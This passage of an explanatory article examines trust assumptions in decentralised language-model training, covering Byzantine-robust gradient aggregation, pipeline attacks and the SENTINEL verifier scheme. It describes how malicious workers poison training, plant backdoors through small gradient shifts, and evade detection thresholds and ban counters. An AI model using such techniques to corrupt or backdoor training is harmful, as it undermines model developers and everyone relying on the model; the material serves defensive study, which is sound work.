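# Trust assumptions in decentralised training: honest majorities in each stage and trusted coordinators

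## What is being trusted in decentralised training?

Decentralised training means training one machine-learning model on computers that belong to independent parties and exchange their results over the internet. Large models are normally trained in data centres, where one company owns every machine and very fast cables connect them. Those data centres are expensive, which is the main reason people use decentralised training instead. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, built a system for cheap rented machines that can become unavailable at any moment, or for hardware that several groups pool. They trained a language model of about a billion parameters on 400 modest graphics processors (GPUs) over roughly four weeks. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls this style of training "now well established".

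A machine in a data centre can break, but its owner has no reason to make it return false results. When strangers supply the machines, a participant can send back any numbers they like, and may profit from doing so. SWARM copes well with machines that break, because a run survives as long as one machine is working for each part of the model and one more is routing the data. It offers no protection against a machine that stays online and sends bad results. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, pointed out that the system rests on "the assumption of good actors".

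Later work tries to replace that with assumptions a real open network might satisfy. It usually assumes that malicious machines are a minority in every part of the system and that certain coordinating machines are honest. What these assumptions require depends on which machine sends what to which. Here, a *worker* is any machine that computes part of the training, and a *malicious worker* is one that may send anything (the technical literature calls it Byzantine).

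### One training step

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a function with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. Cut the chain into consecutive groups of layers, and write $f_s$ for group number $s$ and $\theta^{(s)}$ for its parameters. A training step begins with a batch of text, $h^{(0)}$, and runs forwards through the groups:

$$h^{(s)} = f_s\left(h^{(s-1)};\ \theta^{(s)}\right)$$

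The output $h^{(s)}$ is the *activation* of group $s$ and the input to the next group. After the last group, the program compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and computes the loss $L$, a single number that is larger when the prediction is worse.

Then the step runs backwards. Each group receives the *activation gradient* $\partial L/\partial h^{(s)}$ from the group after it, which measures how the loss would have changed if the activation had been slightly different. The group uses the chain rule to compute the parameter gradient, $\partial L/\partial \theta^{(s)}$, which gives the direction in which to adjust its own parameters, and the activation gradient $\partial L/\partial h^{(s-1)}$, which it sends to the group before it. When the backward pass reaches the start of the chain, every group adjusts its parameters slightly to lower the loss, and the next step begins.

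People rarely think about these intermediate numbers when training on a single machine, but when the groups run on different people's machines, every number is sent by someone the recipient doesn't know.

### Dividing the work among strangers

The simplest way to divide the work is *data parallelism*. Every worker holds the whole model and processes its own batch, and the workers then average their parameter gradients to keep the copies identical. The whole model has to fit on each participant's machine, which rules out large models on home hardware. The gradients are also large. Ryabinin and colleagues put them at 2 GB per worker for every round of averaging in a model with a billion parameters.

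*Pipeline parallelism* gives each worker one group of layers, a *stage*, and the workers pass activations forwards and activation gradients back. It can suit slow connections, especially when the model is large. In a simplified analysis with layers of width $n$, the arithmetic grows as $n^3$ and the messages only as $n^2$, so workers training larger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network. Ryabinin and colleagues found that, on a 500 Mb/s link, GPUs were busy 18% of the time with the small layers of BERT, an early language model, and 82% of the time with layers the size of GPT-3's.

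Real systems combine the two. In *SENTINEL*, a scheme from the company Pluralis Research for catching bad workers in a pipeline, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) split a 16-layer model into 16 stages and gave each stage to 8 workers, 128 in all. The workers can be pictured as a grid with 16 columns, one per stage, and 8 rows. The eight workers in a column are *replicas*, meaning they hold the same parameters but process different data.

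Two kinds of data move across this grid, and they raise different problems of trust. Within a column, the replicas average their parameter gradients. All eight estimate the same quantity, so their gradients should roughly agree, and an extreme one stands out. *Robust aggregation* relies on this agreement to combine the gradients so that a few false values cannot change the result much.

There is no averaging between columns. A worker at stage 5 computes on whatever it receives from stage 4. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a malicious stage that passes on a vector of zeros. With only one pipeline, the next stage has nothing to compare the zeros with, and the error affects every later stage. Eight replicas help because a machine placed between the columns could compare eight outputs, but those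 outputs come from eight different batches, so honest ones differ too.

### One batch through SWARM

In a fixed grid, a worker always passes its output to the next worker in its row. SWARM has no rows; instead, machines called *trainer nodes*, which need no GPU, carry the data from stage to stage and choose a worker each time.

To process a small batch (four pieces of text in the experiment by Dolatabadi and colleagues), a trainer node consults a shared directory, a database spread over many machines, to see which workers are serving stage 1. It picks the worker with the least accumulated processing time, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as many batches. The worker computes its activation and returns it to the trainer, which keeps a copy and looks for a worker at stage 2. After all sixteen stages, the loss is known, and the trainer starts the backward pass, from stage 16 to stage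 1. Because it has kept the activations, it can use different workers for this pass. If a worker fails to answer, the trainer bans it for a few minutes and sends the batch to another worker at the same stage.

Meanwhile each worker adds up the parameter gradients from the batches it has handled. In this experiment an update was due after every 512 pieces of text, or 128 small batches, which is four batches for each of the 32 trainer nodes and about sixteen for each worker. The eight replicas of each stage then average their gradients among themselves and update their parameters.

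This routing improves speed but makes malicious workers harder to contain. Suppose one of the eight workers at each of sixteen stages is malicious, all workers are equally fast, and the trainers choose independently. The probability that a batch avoids every malicious worker in the forward pass is then $(7/8)^{16}$, about 0.12, so an eighth of the workers can directly corrupt about 88% of the batches. In a fixed grid, the same sixteen malicious workers could all sit in one row, where they would directly corrupt only one batch in eight. Dolatabadi and colleagues also note that under SWARM's routing, an undetected malicious worker can pollute any worker in the next stage.

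Trust also depends on who runs the trainer nodes. In the original SWARM, participants run them as an extra process on their own machines, whereas in SENTINEL the organiser of the training run does. Whoever runs a trainer can read and alter any signal it carries, so this difference greatly changes who is trusted, even though the software is nearly the same.

### What a malicious participant may want

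"Malicious" covers people with different aims. Some want to stop the training. For example, a competitor or someone who objects to the model might send false signals until the loss stops falling. Dolatabadi and colleagues mainly address this threat.

Another motive is the reward. Long observes that when a network rewards contributions of computing power, participants have an obvious incentive to fake the calculation and collect the reward without doing the work. Such a participant may well want the run to succeed, especially if the reward is a share in the finished model.

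A subtler attacker wants the run to succeed and the model to carry a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. Lu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attackers planted backdoors without access to the original data.

Some attackers only want to read the training data. Lu and colleagues cite work that reconstructs training inputs from gradients within a few iterations, and other work that extracts labels with 100% accuracy. They worry most about models being fine-tuned on medical or legal text. Long also lists theft of the credentials that prove ownership of the model, and seizure of the network.

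These aims overlap a little. A worker that returns zeros saves its owner electricity and also wrecks the run, so a check for false values deals with both. But a snoop can perform every calculation correctly, so it would pass the check that Lu and colleagues propose, which catches tampering by doing the work twice and comparing the results. Someone planting a backdoor takes care to leave ordinary performance intact, so a normal loss curve is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors and inference about the training data among the threats that their scheme leaves open.

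Protections against snooping do not guard against false results either. Encryption can hide the data from a worker without establishing that the worker did the calculation. Adding random noise to the gradients, another standard way to protect privacy, would probably make false values harder to spot, since values from honest workers would vary more.

A participant's aim matters most when the protection is a financial penalty. Some networks ask participants for a *stake*, a deposit they lose if a check finds them cheating. This can make cheating irrational for someone who wants to make money, but a saboteur may accept the loss. Long sees a use for this, since outsiders who judged a run to be dangerous could spend heavily to derail it by joining repeatedly and contributing bad gradients. This option exists only where the protection is financial, and it becomes less effective as checks on the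 work improve.

### What a trust assumption has to specify

The assumption that "most of the workers are honest" is too vague to check. A usable version must specify who is trusted and for what job, what fraction of the others may be malicious, which group that fraction applies to, how long that limit must hold, and whether the attackers may coordinate or adapt to the defence.

Which group needs the honest majority is easy to overlook but matters a great deal. Five malicious workers are under 4% of the 128 in the grid, but if they all serve the same stage, they are five of its eight workers, and a rule that follows the majority in that stage will follow them.

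A stage can lose its honest majority over time because its membership changes. In the original SWARM, workers join and leave freely, and every 300 seconds a worker may move from the least busy stage to the busiest one. A stage with three malicious workers out of eight loses its honest majority if two honest workers leave. Coordination between attackers also matters. Attackers who behave well for weeks and then strike together pose a different problem from attackers who each misbehave at random moments. An attacker who has read the detection rule can also try to misbehave only as much as the rule allows.

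Dolatabadi and colleagues are unusually explicit about most of this. Their scheme puts a *verifier node* between each pair of consecutive stages, to compare every signal with a running average of earlier ones and flag the outliers. In SWARM the trainer nodes take on this role. Collected from the definition, the description of the method, the footnotes and the appendix, the assumptions are these:

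| Part of the assumption | SENTINEL |
|---|---|
| Who is trusted outright | The verifier nodes, and the workers that hold the first and last layers |
| For what job | Verifier nodes: to carry and judge every signal honestly. First and last layers: to handle user data and compute the loss |
| Malicious fraction allowed | Below one half |
| Counted over | Each stage separately |
| For how long | The whole run, after a warm-up period with honest workers only |
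| Collusion | None at first; the experiments then allow some |
| Adaptation | No explicit limit; one experiment uses attackers who know the detection rule |
| Left outside | Cheating when replicas average their parameter gradients |

Let $d_s$ be the number of workers at stage $s$ and $B_s$ the set of malicious ones. The malicious fraction is $\gamma_s = |B_s|/d_s$, and the *honest majority* assumption is that $\gamma_s < 1/2$ for every $s$. With eight replicas, a stage can have at most three malicious workers, because four is exactly half. The definition does not include time, so on a network where people come and go, one has to read the assumption as applying at every moment of the run.

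The warm-up is a sizeable concession, taking up 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiments while the verifier nodes learn what normal signals look like. Dolatabadi and colleagues defend it as common practice and describe how it would work for a model with 40 stages. The owner first trains on 40 of its own machines, one per stage, and then opens seven more places at each stage to the public. The public supplies 280 of the 320 workers, and the owner keeps its one trusted worker at every stage in case the public workers drop out. An honest majority then requires that no more than three of the seven public workers at any stage be malicious.

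Another method has to cover the last row of the table. The workers who might send false activations also average their parameter gradients later, and the verifier nodes do not ensure that they do this honestly. Dolatabadi and colleagues regard the two problems as complementary and suggest adding robust aggregation, which has its own limit on the number of malicious workers.

SENTINEL's trusted verifier nodes fit awkwardly with a 2024 statement by Long, one of its authors, that tolerance of malicious machines "implies no master node or parameter server". SENTINEL has no single master, but every signal between stages passes through machines that the organiser controls. Dolatabadi and colleagues write that if volunteers ran those machines instead, the network would need a way to authenticate them, which they leave to future work.

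## Why must honest workers outnumber malicious ones?

Suppose the eight replicas of one stage each report a single number, their estimate of one component of the parameter gradient. Four honest replicas report values near one number and four malicious ones report values near another, so that four values are near 1 and four are near −1. Whoever combines them has no other information. The right answer is about 1 or about −1, depending on which group is honest. The eight numbers are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those numbers gives the same answer in both, and its error is about 1 or more in at least one of them. Tossing a coin to choose a group doesn't help, because the average error is still about 1. The attackers can also increase the unavoidable error by reporting more extreme values. If they report −1,000, it grows to about 500.

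When five of eight workers are honest and three are malicious, someone who knows that at least five are honest can look for five whose reports agree. Any two groups of five drawn from eight workers share at least two members, so the attackers can't form a false group of five without two honest workers, whose reports they don't control. With four honest and four malicious workers, this check fails because two groups of four need not overlap, and the attackers can form a false group by themselves.

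Suppose a rule combines gradients from $n$ workers, $f$ of whom are malicious. The guaranteed overlap is $n - 2f$, which is positive only if fewer than half the workers are malicious. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, state the general result that no rule can keep its worst-case error finite, relative to the spread of the honest gradients, unless $n > 2f$. This applies when the gradients are the only evidence. A scheme that also has trusted reference data can survive a malicious majority by testing each gradient against that data.

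An honest majority helps only if the rule for combining workers' reports makes use of it. If five honest workers report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and three attackers report 100, the mean is 38.1. The median of eight numbers is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth in order, here 1.15, which is within the honest range. If four honest workers report 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 and four attackers report 100, the mean is 50.5 and the median is 50.6, both far outside the honest range. Taking the lower of the two middle numbers would give 1.2, but attackers who know the rule will report −100 instead, making the lower middle number −100.

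*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one malicious worker who knows the other workers' gradients can set any weighted sum of the gradients, including the mean, to any value. For example, if seven honest workers send numbers that add up to 7, an attacker who sends −15 makes the average of all eight −1, which reverses the direction of the update.

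### Rules that withstand a minority

A gradient has millions or billions of components, so there is no obvious way to sort whole gradients and take the middle one. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers can defeat a rule that chooses the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. The first attacker sends a gradient so far away that the average of all eight gradients moves far from the honest ones, and the second sends exactly that average. The average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance, so the rule picks the second attacker's gradient.

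Their alternative, *Krum*, leaves distant gradients out of the calculation. Each gradient $g_i$ gets a score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains only the $n - f - 2$ other gradients closest to it. Krum uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the rest. With eight workers and $f = 2$, each score counts four neighbours, so a gradient sent from far away can no longer help an accomplice.

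The original guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, which allows two attackers among eight workers but not three. It also requires the typical error in each honest gradient to be small compared with the true gradient's length, less than about 16% of it for $n = 8$ and $f = 2$. Larger batches reduce the error, but the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition gets harder to meet.

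Later papers usually say that Krum tolerates any share of malicious workers under half, but they are discussing a slightly different rule and a different guarantee. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) discards one fewer gradient from each score and proves a bound on the error for every $f < n/2$. In either version, someone has to choose $f$ without knowing who is malicious. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore treats the assumed number of attackers as separate from the true number.

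Krum has a weakness because it measures distance over all the components at once. Suppose a model has a million parameters and two honest gradients typically differ by 0.001 in each component. The distance between them is then $0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$. An attacker can change one component by 1, a thousand times the normal difference, and the distance rises only to about 1.4.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) introduced *Bulyan* to close this gap. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to collect a set of plausible gradients, then, for each component, averages only the values nearest the median. Both steps discard some workers' values, so the rule needs more than four times as many workers as attackers. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the condition as $n \geq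 4f + 3$, where $n$ is the number of workers and $f$ the number of attackers, so eight replicas can include only one attacker.

*Centred clipping*, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proposed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, instead limits how far each worker can move the result. It starts from the previous round's combined gradient $v$ and computes

$$v' = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

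so a worker whose gradient lies further than $\tau$ from $v$ counts as if it lay at distance $\tau$. In the example with five honest numbers, let $v = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The honest differences cancel out, each report of 100 counts as +0.5, and the result is $1 + 1.5/8$, or about 1.19.

With four attackers and four honest workers, the same step gives 1.25. The rule uses the previous result as extra evidence, which the symmetry argument leaves out, but attackers can make that evidence unreliable over several rounds. Once the result has moved well past the honest numbers, the attackers' pushes of 0.5 each cancel the honest workers' pulls of 0.5 each, so it never returns. With five attackers and three honest workers, the result would drift towards the false value by 0.125 per round while the honest numbers stayed the same.

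Karimireddy and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a malicious fraction of up to 10%. In a group of eight workers, one malicious worker is 12.5%, so the proof does not cover it. The bound is also very loose, since at 10% it allows a squared error 400 times the typical squared distance between honest gradients. They say they did not try to optimise these constants, and the rule did much better in their experiments, including one with 11 malicious workers out of 25.

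| Rule | Condition for the guarantee | Attackers allowed among 8 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Median of single numbers | $n > 2f$ | 3 |
| Krum, original | $n > 2f + 2$ | 2 |
| Krum, adapted | $n > 2f$ | 3 |
| Bulyan | $n \geq 4f + 3$ | 1 |
| Centred clipping | $f \leq 0.1n$ | 0 |

SENTINEL's assumption of an honest majority at every stage is therefore weaker than what some of these guarantees require. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum and with Bulyan while three of the eight workers at each stage were malicious, which is outside the original conditions for both rules. The final losses were 3.87 and 3.88, compared with 3.83 for SENTINEL with ordinary averaging. However, the attackers falsified the signals between stages and did not attack the averaging. The experiment therefore suggests that adding either rule to SENTINEL does little harm, but it did not test whether the rules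 would stop false parameter gradients at that ratio.

### Where the one-third limit comes from

Discussions of Byzantine machines often give the limit as one third instead of one half. The one-third limit applies to the problem of *agreement*, in which one machine announces a value to the others and all the honest machines must settle on the same value. If the announcer is honest, they must settle on the value it announced. Without digital signatures, this requires the total number of machines to be more than three times the number of attackers, a result that Lamport, Shostak and Pease published in 1982.

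One malicious machine among three can make the two honest ones accept different values. Suppose machine A sends B the value 1, but C tells B that A sent 0. B cannot tell whether A sent them different values or C is misreporting what it received. If C is misreporting, A is honest, so B has to accept 1. Now suppose that A is the malicious one and did send 0 to C. C hears from B that A sent 1, so it faces the same uncertainty and has to accept 0, while B accepts 1. Adding a fourth machine solves this, because each receiver can take the majority of three reports.

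Signatures are another way to remove the problem. If A must sign its messages, C cannot forge a 0 from A, and two contradictory messages with A's signature prove that A cheated. The one-third limit no longer applies, as long as messages arrive within a known time.

Workers can agree on a gradient that is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways to use an agreement protocol for training and found neither satisfactory. If the workers agree on the data, they must all process the same data, which defeats the purpose of sharing the work. If they agree on the update instead, they still can't tell whether the proposer computed it correctly.

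Robust aggregation deals with this second problem and usually leaves agreement to a trusted coordinator. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable central server that receives one gradient from each worker and sends the same result to everyone. A group without such a server must solve both problems.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs an honest majority but no trusted machine. Participants sign every message they broadcast, and they publish a hash, a short fingerprint, of their gradients before exchanging the gradients themselves. They ban anyone who broadcasts two contradictory messages. Each participant combines one slice of the gradient by centred clipping, and randomly chosen participants recompute the work of others. The method requires every worker to hold the whole model and have access to the data, so it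 does not apply directly to a pipeline.

### Damage from within normal variation

A malicious minority too small to take over can still do damage. In the example with five honest numbers, three attackers moved the median from 1.0 to 1.15 by sending 100. They would have moved it just as far by sending 1.2, the highest honest number, which is less conspicuous.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) used this principle to design an attack in *A Little Is Enough*. The attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each component from their own honest calculations, so they don't need to see anyone else's. They then all send the mean plus a small multiple $z$ of the standard deviation. If a few honest workers send values further from the mean on the same side, those workers and the attackers together form a majority, and the median is the attackers' false value. For 24 attackers among 50 workers,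 Baruch and colleagues calculate that $z$ can be as large as 1.75. This is slightly too high, because they look for the outlying honest workers among all 50 when only 26 are honest. Using 26 gives about 1.4.

Krum is especially vulnerable to this attack. In a model with $D$ parameters whose honest gradients have standard deviation $\sigma$ in each component, the average squared distance is $2D\sigma^2$ between two honest gradients and $(1 + z^2)D\sigma^2$ between an honest gradient and a malicious one. If $z$ is below 1, the malicious gradient is on average closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other, so Krum tends to select it.

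Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a small network that classifies images from the CIFAR10 collection with 59.6% accuracy. They made 20% of the workers malicious and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% of its original value under Krum, to about 20%. The relative drop was 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a rule that averages values near the median, and 28% under plain averaging. Plain averaging did best because it dilutes a small shift among all the workers, but it doesn't protect against a large one.

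The same method can plant a backdoor. With 24% of workers malicious and the shift limited to 0.2 standard deviations, adding a pattern of bright pixels to test images made the network choose the attackers' label for 95% of them under Krum and 84% under Bulyan. The models were small, so these percentages probably don't transfer to a large language model, but the geometry that makes Krum pick the false gradient still applies, and its effect becomes more reliable as the number of parameters grows.

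Small malicious shifts do most of their harm by adding up over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that an aggregation rule that treats each round separately can be left with an error proportional to the malicious fraction and the gradient noise, however long training lasts. They propose *worker momentum*, in which each worker sends a running average of its own recent gradients. Suppose honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker adds a constant 0.3. The noise hides this shift in a single message, but averaging over 100 steps reduces the noise to about 0.1, so the shift stands out.

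This works only if the same workers are malicious throughout. If the malicious set can change each round, Karimireddy and colleagues show that the impossibility result applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering participants in advance, which is awkward for a network meant to let anyone join.

### The error that remains

No rule can remove the attackers' influence completely. Suppose five workers report 0 and three report 1. If the three are malicious, a robust rule must return 0, because all the honest workers agree on it. But the malicious workers could instead be three of the five who reported 0. The honest average would then be 0.6, and the honest variance, the average squared distance from that average, would be 0.24. The reports are the same, so the rule still returns 0. Its squared error is 0.36, which is 1.5 times the honest variance.

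The same construction gives a minimum of $f/(n - 2f)$ for any rule, measured as the worst-case squared error divided by the honest variance. The denominator is the overlap from the symmetry argument, so the minimum rises steeply as the attackers approach half. Bareilles and colleagues calculated tighter limits for Krum and gave the first proof that *MultiKrum* is robust. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients instead of keeping one, and practitioners had long preferred it without a proof. For eight workers, their formulas (with the adapted Krum, and MultiKrum averaging $n - f$ gradients) give these ranges for the worst case:

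| Attackers among 8 | Minimum for any rule | Krum | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.75 to 6.8 | 0.67 to 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 to 8.7 | 2.0 to 5.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 14.6 | 1.5 to 13.5 |

MultiKrum's advantage is clearest with one attacker and nearly disappears with three. Going from one attacker to three also raises the unavoidable error ninefold, even though honest workers are the majority in both cases.

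Karimireddy and colleagues give a related lower bound for random gradients instead of the worst case. Any rule can have an expected squared error of at least $\delta\rho^2$, where $\delta$ is the malicious fraction and $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest gradients. This bound does not depend on the number of workers. Adding workers normally makes the average gradient more accurate, but if a fixed share of the new workers is malicious, this part of the error remains.

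*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves that Krum's "approximation ratio" is unbounded even if the attackers send nothing, but this doesn't show that Krum's error is large. The ratio compares Krum's output with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. When the attackers are silent, there is only one possible geometric median, so the permitted margin is zero and any miss, however small, makes the ratio infinite. Krum does miss, because it can only return a gradient that some worker sent.

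In practice, honest workers' gradients may differ for good reasons. With no attackers present, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with half the images in one class, a quarter in the next and so on. Krum and the median-based rules treated gradients from the rare classes as outliers, and accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the two most common classes. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that language data is often imbalanced in this way. An honest majority therefore protects training only if the honest gradients are also reasonably similar, and larger batches help make them so.

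### What changes in a pipeline

All of these rules combine estimates of the same quantity, but the activations at one stage come from different batches. If one replica at stage 4 is processing a recipe and another is processing a court judgment, stage 5 needs the recipe's activation to predict the recipe's next word. The average of the two activations, or the median of all eight, would not correspond to any of the texts being processed.

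Comparing each activation with the current average and discarding the ones that differ most is not enough either. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried this against attackers who sent out-of-date activations. The check flagged every attacker, but 77% of the workers it flagged were honest, and the final loss was 6.25. Comparing activations with a running average reduced the loss to 3.83.

A false activation also corrupts the work of every later stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the error can grow and become noticeable only several stages later, where an honest worker may be blamed for it. The loss for that batch is also wrong, and the activation gradients computed from it carry the error back through every stage, including those before the attacker.

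The earlier calculation for one malicious worker in eight extends to any malicious fraction $q$ at each of $p$ stages. With the same independent routing, the share of batches that meet at least one malicious worker in the forward pass is

$$1 - (1 - q)^p$$

If 5% of the workers at each of 16 stages are malicious, the share of batches that pass through at least one of them in the forward pass is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or about 56%. If the trainer nodes choose new workers for the backward pass, there are fifteen more chances to corrupt a signal, and the share rises to about 80%. Malicious workers can reach half the batches in the forward pass if they make up 4.2% of each stage when there are 16 stages, or 1.7% when there are 40.

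These figures measure exposure, but the damage depends on what the attackers send. In SENTINEL's tests without verification, adding random noise to activations raised the final loss from 3.82 to 3.89, while replacing them with zeros raised it to 11.76. Replacing activation gradients with zeros raised it only to 3.94.

Robust aggregation within each stage cannot repair the corrupted batches. In the SWARM experiment described earlier, each worker handled about sixteen batches per update. With 56% of batches corrupted, about nine of those sixteen would be bad, honest workers included. When the eight replicas then average their parameter gradients, there is no majority of clean gradients, even if all eight replicas are honest.

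SENTINEL's assumption allows much more than 5% of workers to be malicious. If three of the eight workers at each of the sixteen stages corrupt everything they send, the chance that a batch gets through the forward pass untouched is $(5/8)^{16}$, or about one in 1,800. Almost every batch is corrupted even though honest workers are a majority at every stage. A group that averages gradients can keep an attacker for the whole run by limiting its influence on each average, but a pipeline has to find the workers who send false signals and stop using them.

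## How does a verifier catch a bad worker inside a pipeline?

Lu and colleagues proposed repeating every worker's calculation on another machine. This would catch false signals but tie up half the network's machines, so Dolatabadi and colleagues looked for a check that repeats none of the work.

In *Position* (2024), Lu and colleagues observe that existing defences mostly look for outliers among gradients. In a pipeline, an honest activation can be far from the average, so SENTINEL's verifier nodes test whether an activation's distance from the average is normal for its stage.

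### A running average for each stage

During the honest warm-up, the verifier nodes record signals without judging them. At step $t$, replica $r$ of stage $s$ sends the activation $h_t^{(s,r)}$, and the verifier node updates a running average for that stage:

$$m_t^{(s)} = \beta\, m_{t-1}^{(s)} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{|R_t|}\sum_{r \in R_t} h_t^{(s,r)}$$

$R_t$ is the set of replicas whose signals passed the test at this step, so the average excludes flagged signals. The node keeps a second average of the same form for activation gradients. In the main experiments, $\beta$ was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for activation gradients.

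With $\beta = 0.9$, the newest step supplies 10% of the average, and the weight of every older step shrinks by a tenth with each new step. After 22 steps, all earlier steps have a combined weight of less than 10%. Old steps have to lose weight quickly because the model keeps changing, and a signal that was normal 500 steps ago may not be normal now.

This means that the warm-up's influence on it also fades. The thresholds described below use the last 100 steps, so the verifier nodes' standard for a normal signal comes almost entirely from a population that may include attackers soon after public workers join. The warm-up is also long because signals change rapidly early in training. When Dolatabadi and colleagues started the checks sooner, the verifier nodes flagged many honest workers, though the problem faded after about 1,000 steps.

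### Four distances and a threshold

The verifier node compares each new signal with the average from the previous step, using four measures:

- The *mean absolute difference* is the average size of the difference between corresponding components.
- The *normalised Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance, scaled by the size of the signal. It squares the differences, so a few large errors count for more.
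- The *sign-flip ratio* is the share of components whose sign is opposite to the average's.
- The *sliced Wasserstein distance* compares the overall spread of values, whatever their positions. It projects both signals onto random directions, sorts the results and measures how far one set would have to move to match the other.

For each measure, the node keeps the distances that passed the test over the last 100 steps and finds their quartiles: $q_1$, with a quarter of the distances below it, the median $q_2$, and $q_3$, with a quarter above it. It flags a signal at distance $\Gamma$ if, on any of the four measures,

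$$|\Gamma - q_2| \geq k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

The difference $q_3 - q_1$ is the *interquartile range*, which measures how much normal distances vary. The multiplier $k$ starts at 1.5 for activations and 3 for activation gradients. At each step, the node raises $k$ if too many of the recorded distances fall outside the permitted range and lowers it if too few do. The range also has a minimum width, which for activations is 15% of the median on either side.

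As an invented example, suppose a signal has four components, the running average is (2, −2, 1, −1), and the recorded mean absolute differences have quartiles of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The interquartile range is 0.2, so with $k = 1.5$ the node accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3.

| What the worker sends | Signal | Mean absolute difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its honest activation | (3.2, −1.1, 0.2, −2.1) | 1.0 | Passes |
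| Zeros | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | Flagged |
| The honest activation with signs reversed | (−3.2, 1.1, −0.2, 2.1) | 3.15 | Flagged |
| A copy of the running average | (2, −2, 1, −1) | 0 | Flagged |
| The honest activation plus 0.8 everywhere | (4.0, −0.3, 1.0, −1.3) | 1.0 | Passes |

The node flags the copy of the running average because honest signals are never that close to the average. It misses the addition of 0.8 to every component because this moves two components away from the average and two towards it, by the same total amount. The Euclidean distance rises from about 2.0 to 2.6, though, so a node that also checked it would have a good chance of catching the change.

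Dolatabadi and colleagues tested each of the four measures separately against a mixture of attacks. The mean absolute difference did nearly as well as all four together, but with any of the other three, the final loss stayed above 6.

### From a suspicious signal to a ban

Honest workers sometimes process unusual text, so the node usually doesn't ban a worker for a single flag. Each flag adds one to the worker's violation counter, and the counter drops by one after 100 consecutive clean steps. The node bans the worker when the counter reaches five, or immediately if a deviation is about 100 times the permitted one.

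Without forgiveness, the nodes would ban many honest workers, because the threshold is set to allow occasional false flags. For activation gradients in the main experiments, the target was one false flag per thousand readings on each measure. At that rate, an honest worker would collect between 4 and 16 flags over the 4,000 steps after the warm-up, depending on how often the four measures give false flags at the same step. Forgiveness also lets an attacker misbehave four times and then about once every 100 steps without ever reaching five flags.

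The verifier nodes also have to keep one bad signal from distorting later checks. Suppose a node flags the signal from stage 4 in row 2 of the grid. The honest worker at stage 5 will then compute on a bad input. To avoid blaming that worker, the node marks the batch as tainted and passes the mark to the later verifier nodes. They do not judge row 2 for the rest of that forward pass, and they leave its signals out of their averages. The batch still travels through the remaining stages, so the workers see nothing unusual.

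During the backward pass, the verifier nodes replace the activation gradients in row 2 with the running averages for each stage. If a worker tampers with an activation gradient, the replacement covers only the stages that the tampered gradient has not yet reached.

A replacement gradient has a plausible size but doesn't correspond to any particular text, so the workers in that row combine it with activations it doesn't match. Dolatabadi and colleagues considered sending zeros instead, which would make the batch contribute nothing, but thought this would stall training in the affected row. In their SWARM version, they used zeros and found training more stable. Workers there receive batches from many trainer nodes, so losing one batch matters less.

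### The convergence theorem

Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a theorem meant to show that attackers who stay under the threshold can do only limited harm. The proof begins with the running average. Suppose that each malicious worker adds a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ to its honest signal. If malicious workers make up a fraction $\gamma_s$ of the stage, they shift each step's average by at most $\gamma_s\varepsilon$. The running average is a weighted mean of those averages, so its shift has the same limit:

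$$\lVert \Delta m_t^{(s)} \rVert \leq \gamma_s\,\varepsilon$$

With three malicious workers out of eight and $\varepsilon = 1$, the running average moves by at most 0.375.

The proof then turns to detection. It assumes that the distance measure is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$, meaning that changing its inputs by some amount changes its output by at most $L$ times that amount. The attacker's own perturbation changes the measured distance by at most $L\varepsilon$, and the shift in the average by at most $L\gamma_s\varepsilon$. If the node raises an alarm only when the total change exceeds a fixed threshold $\tau$, an attacker is certain to escape when

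$$\varepsilon \leq \frac{\tau}{L(1+\gamma_s)}$$

Dolatabadi and colleagues treat this as the largest perturbation that can escape. Putting it into a bound on the parameter gradient gives a maximum error of

$$\zeta = \gamma_s\, G_s\, \frac{\tau}{L(1+\gamma_s)}$$

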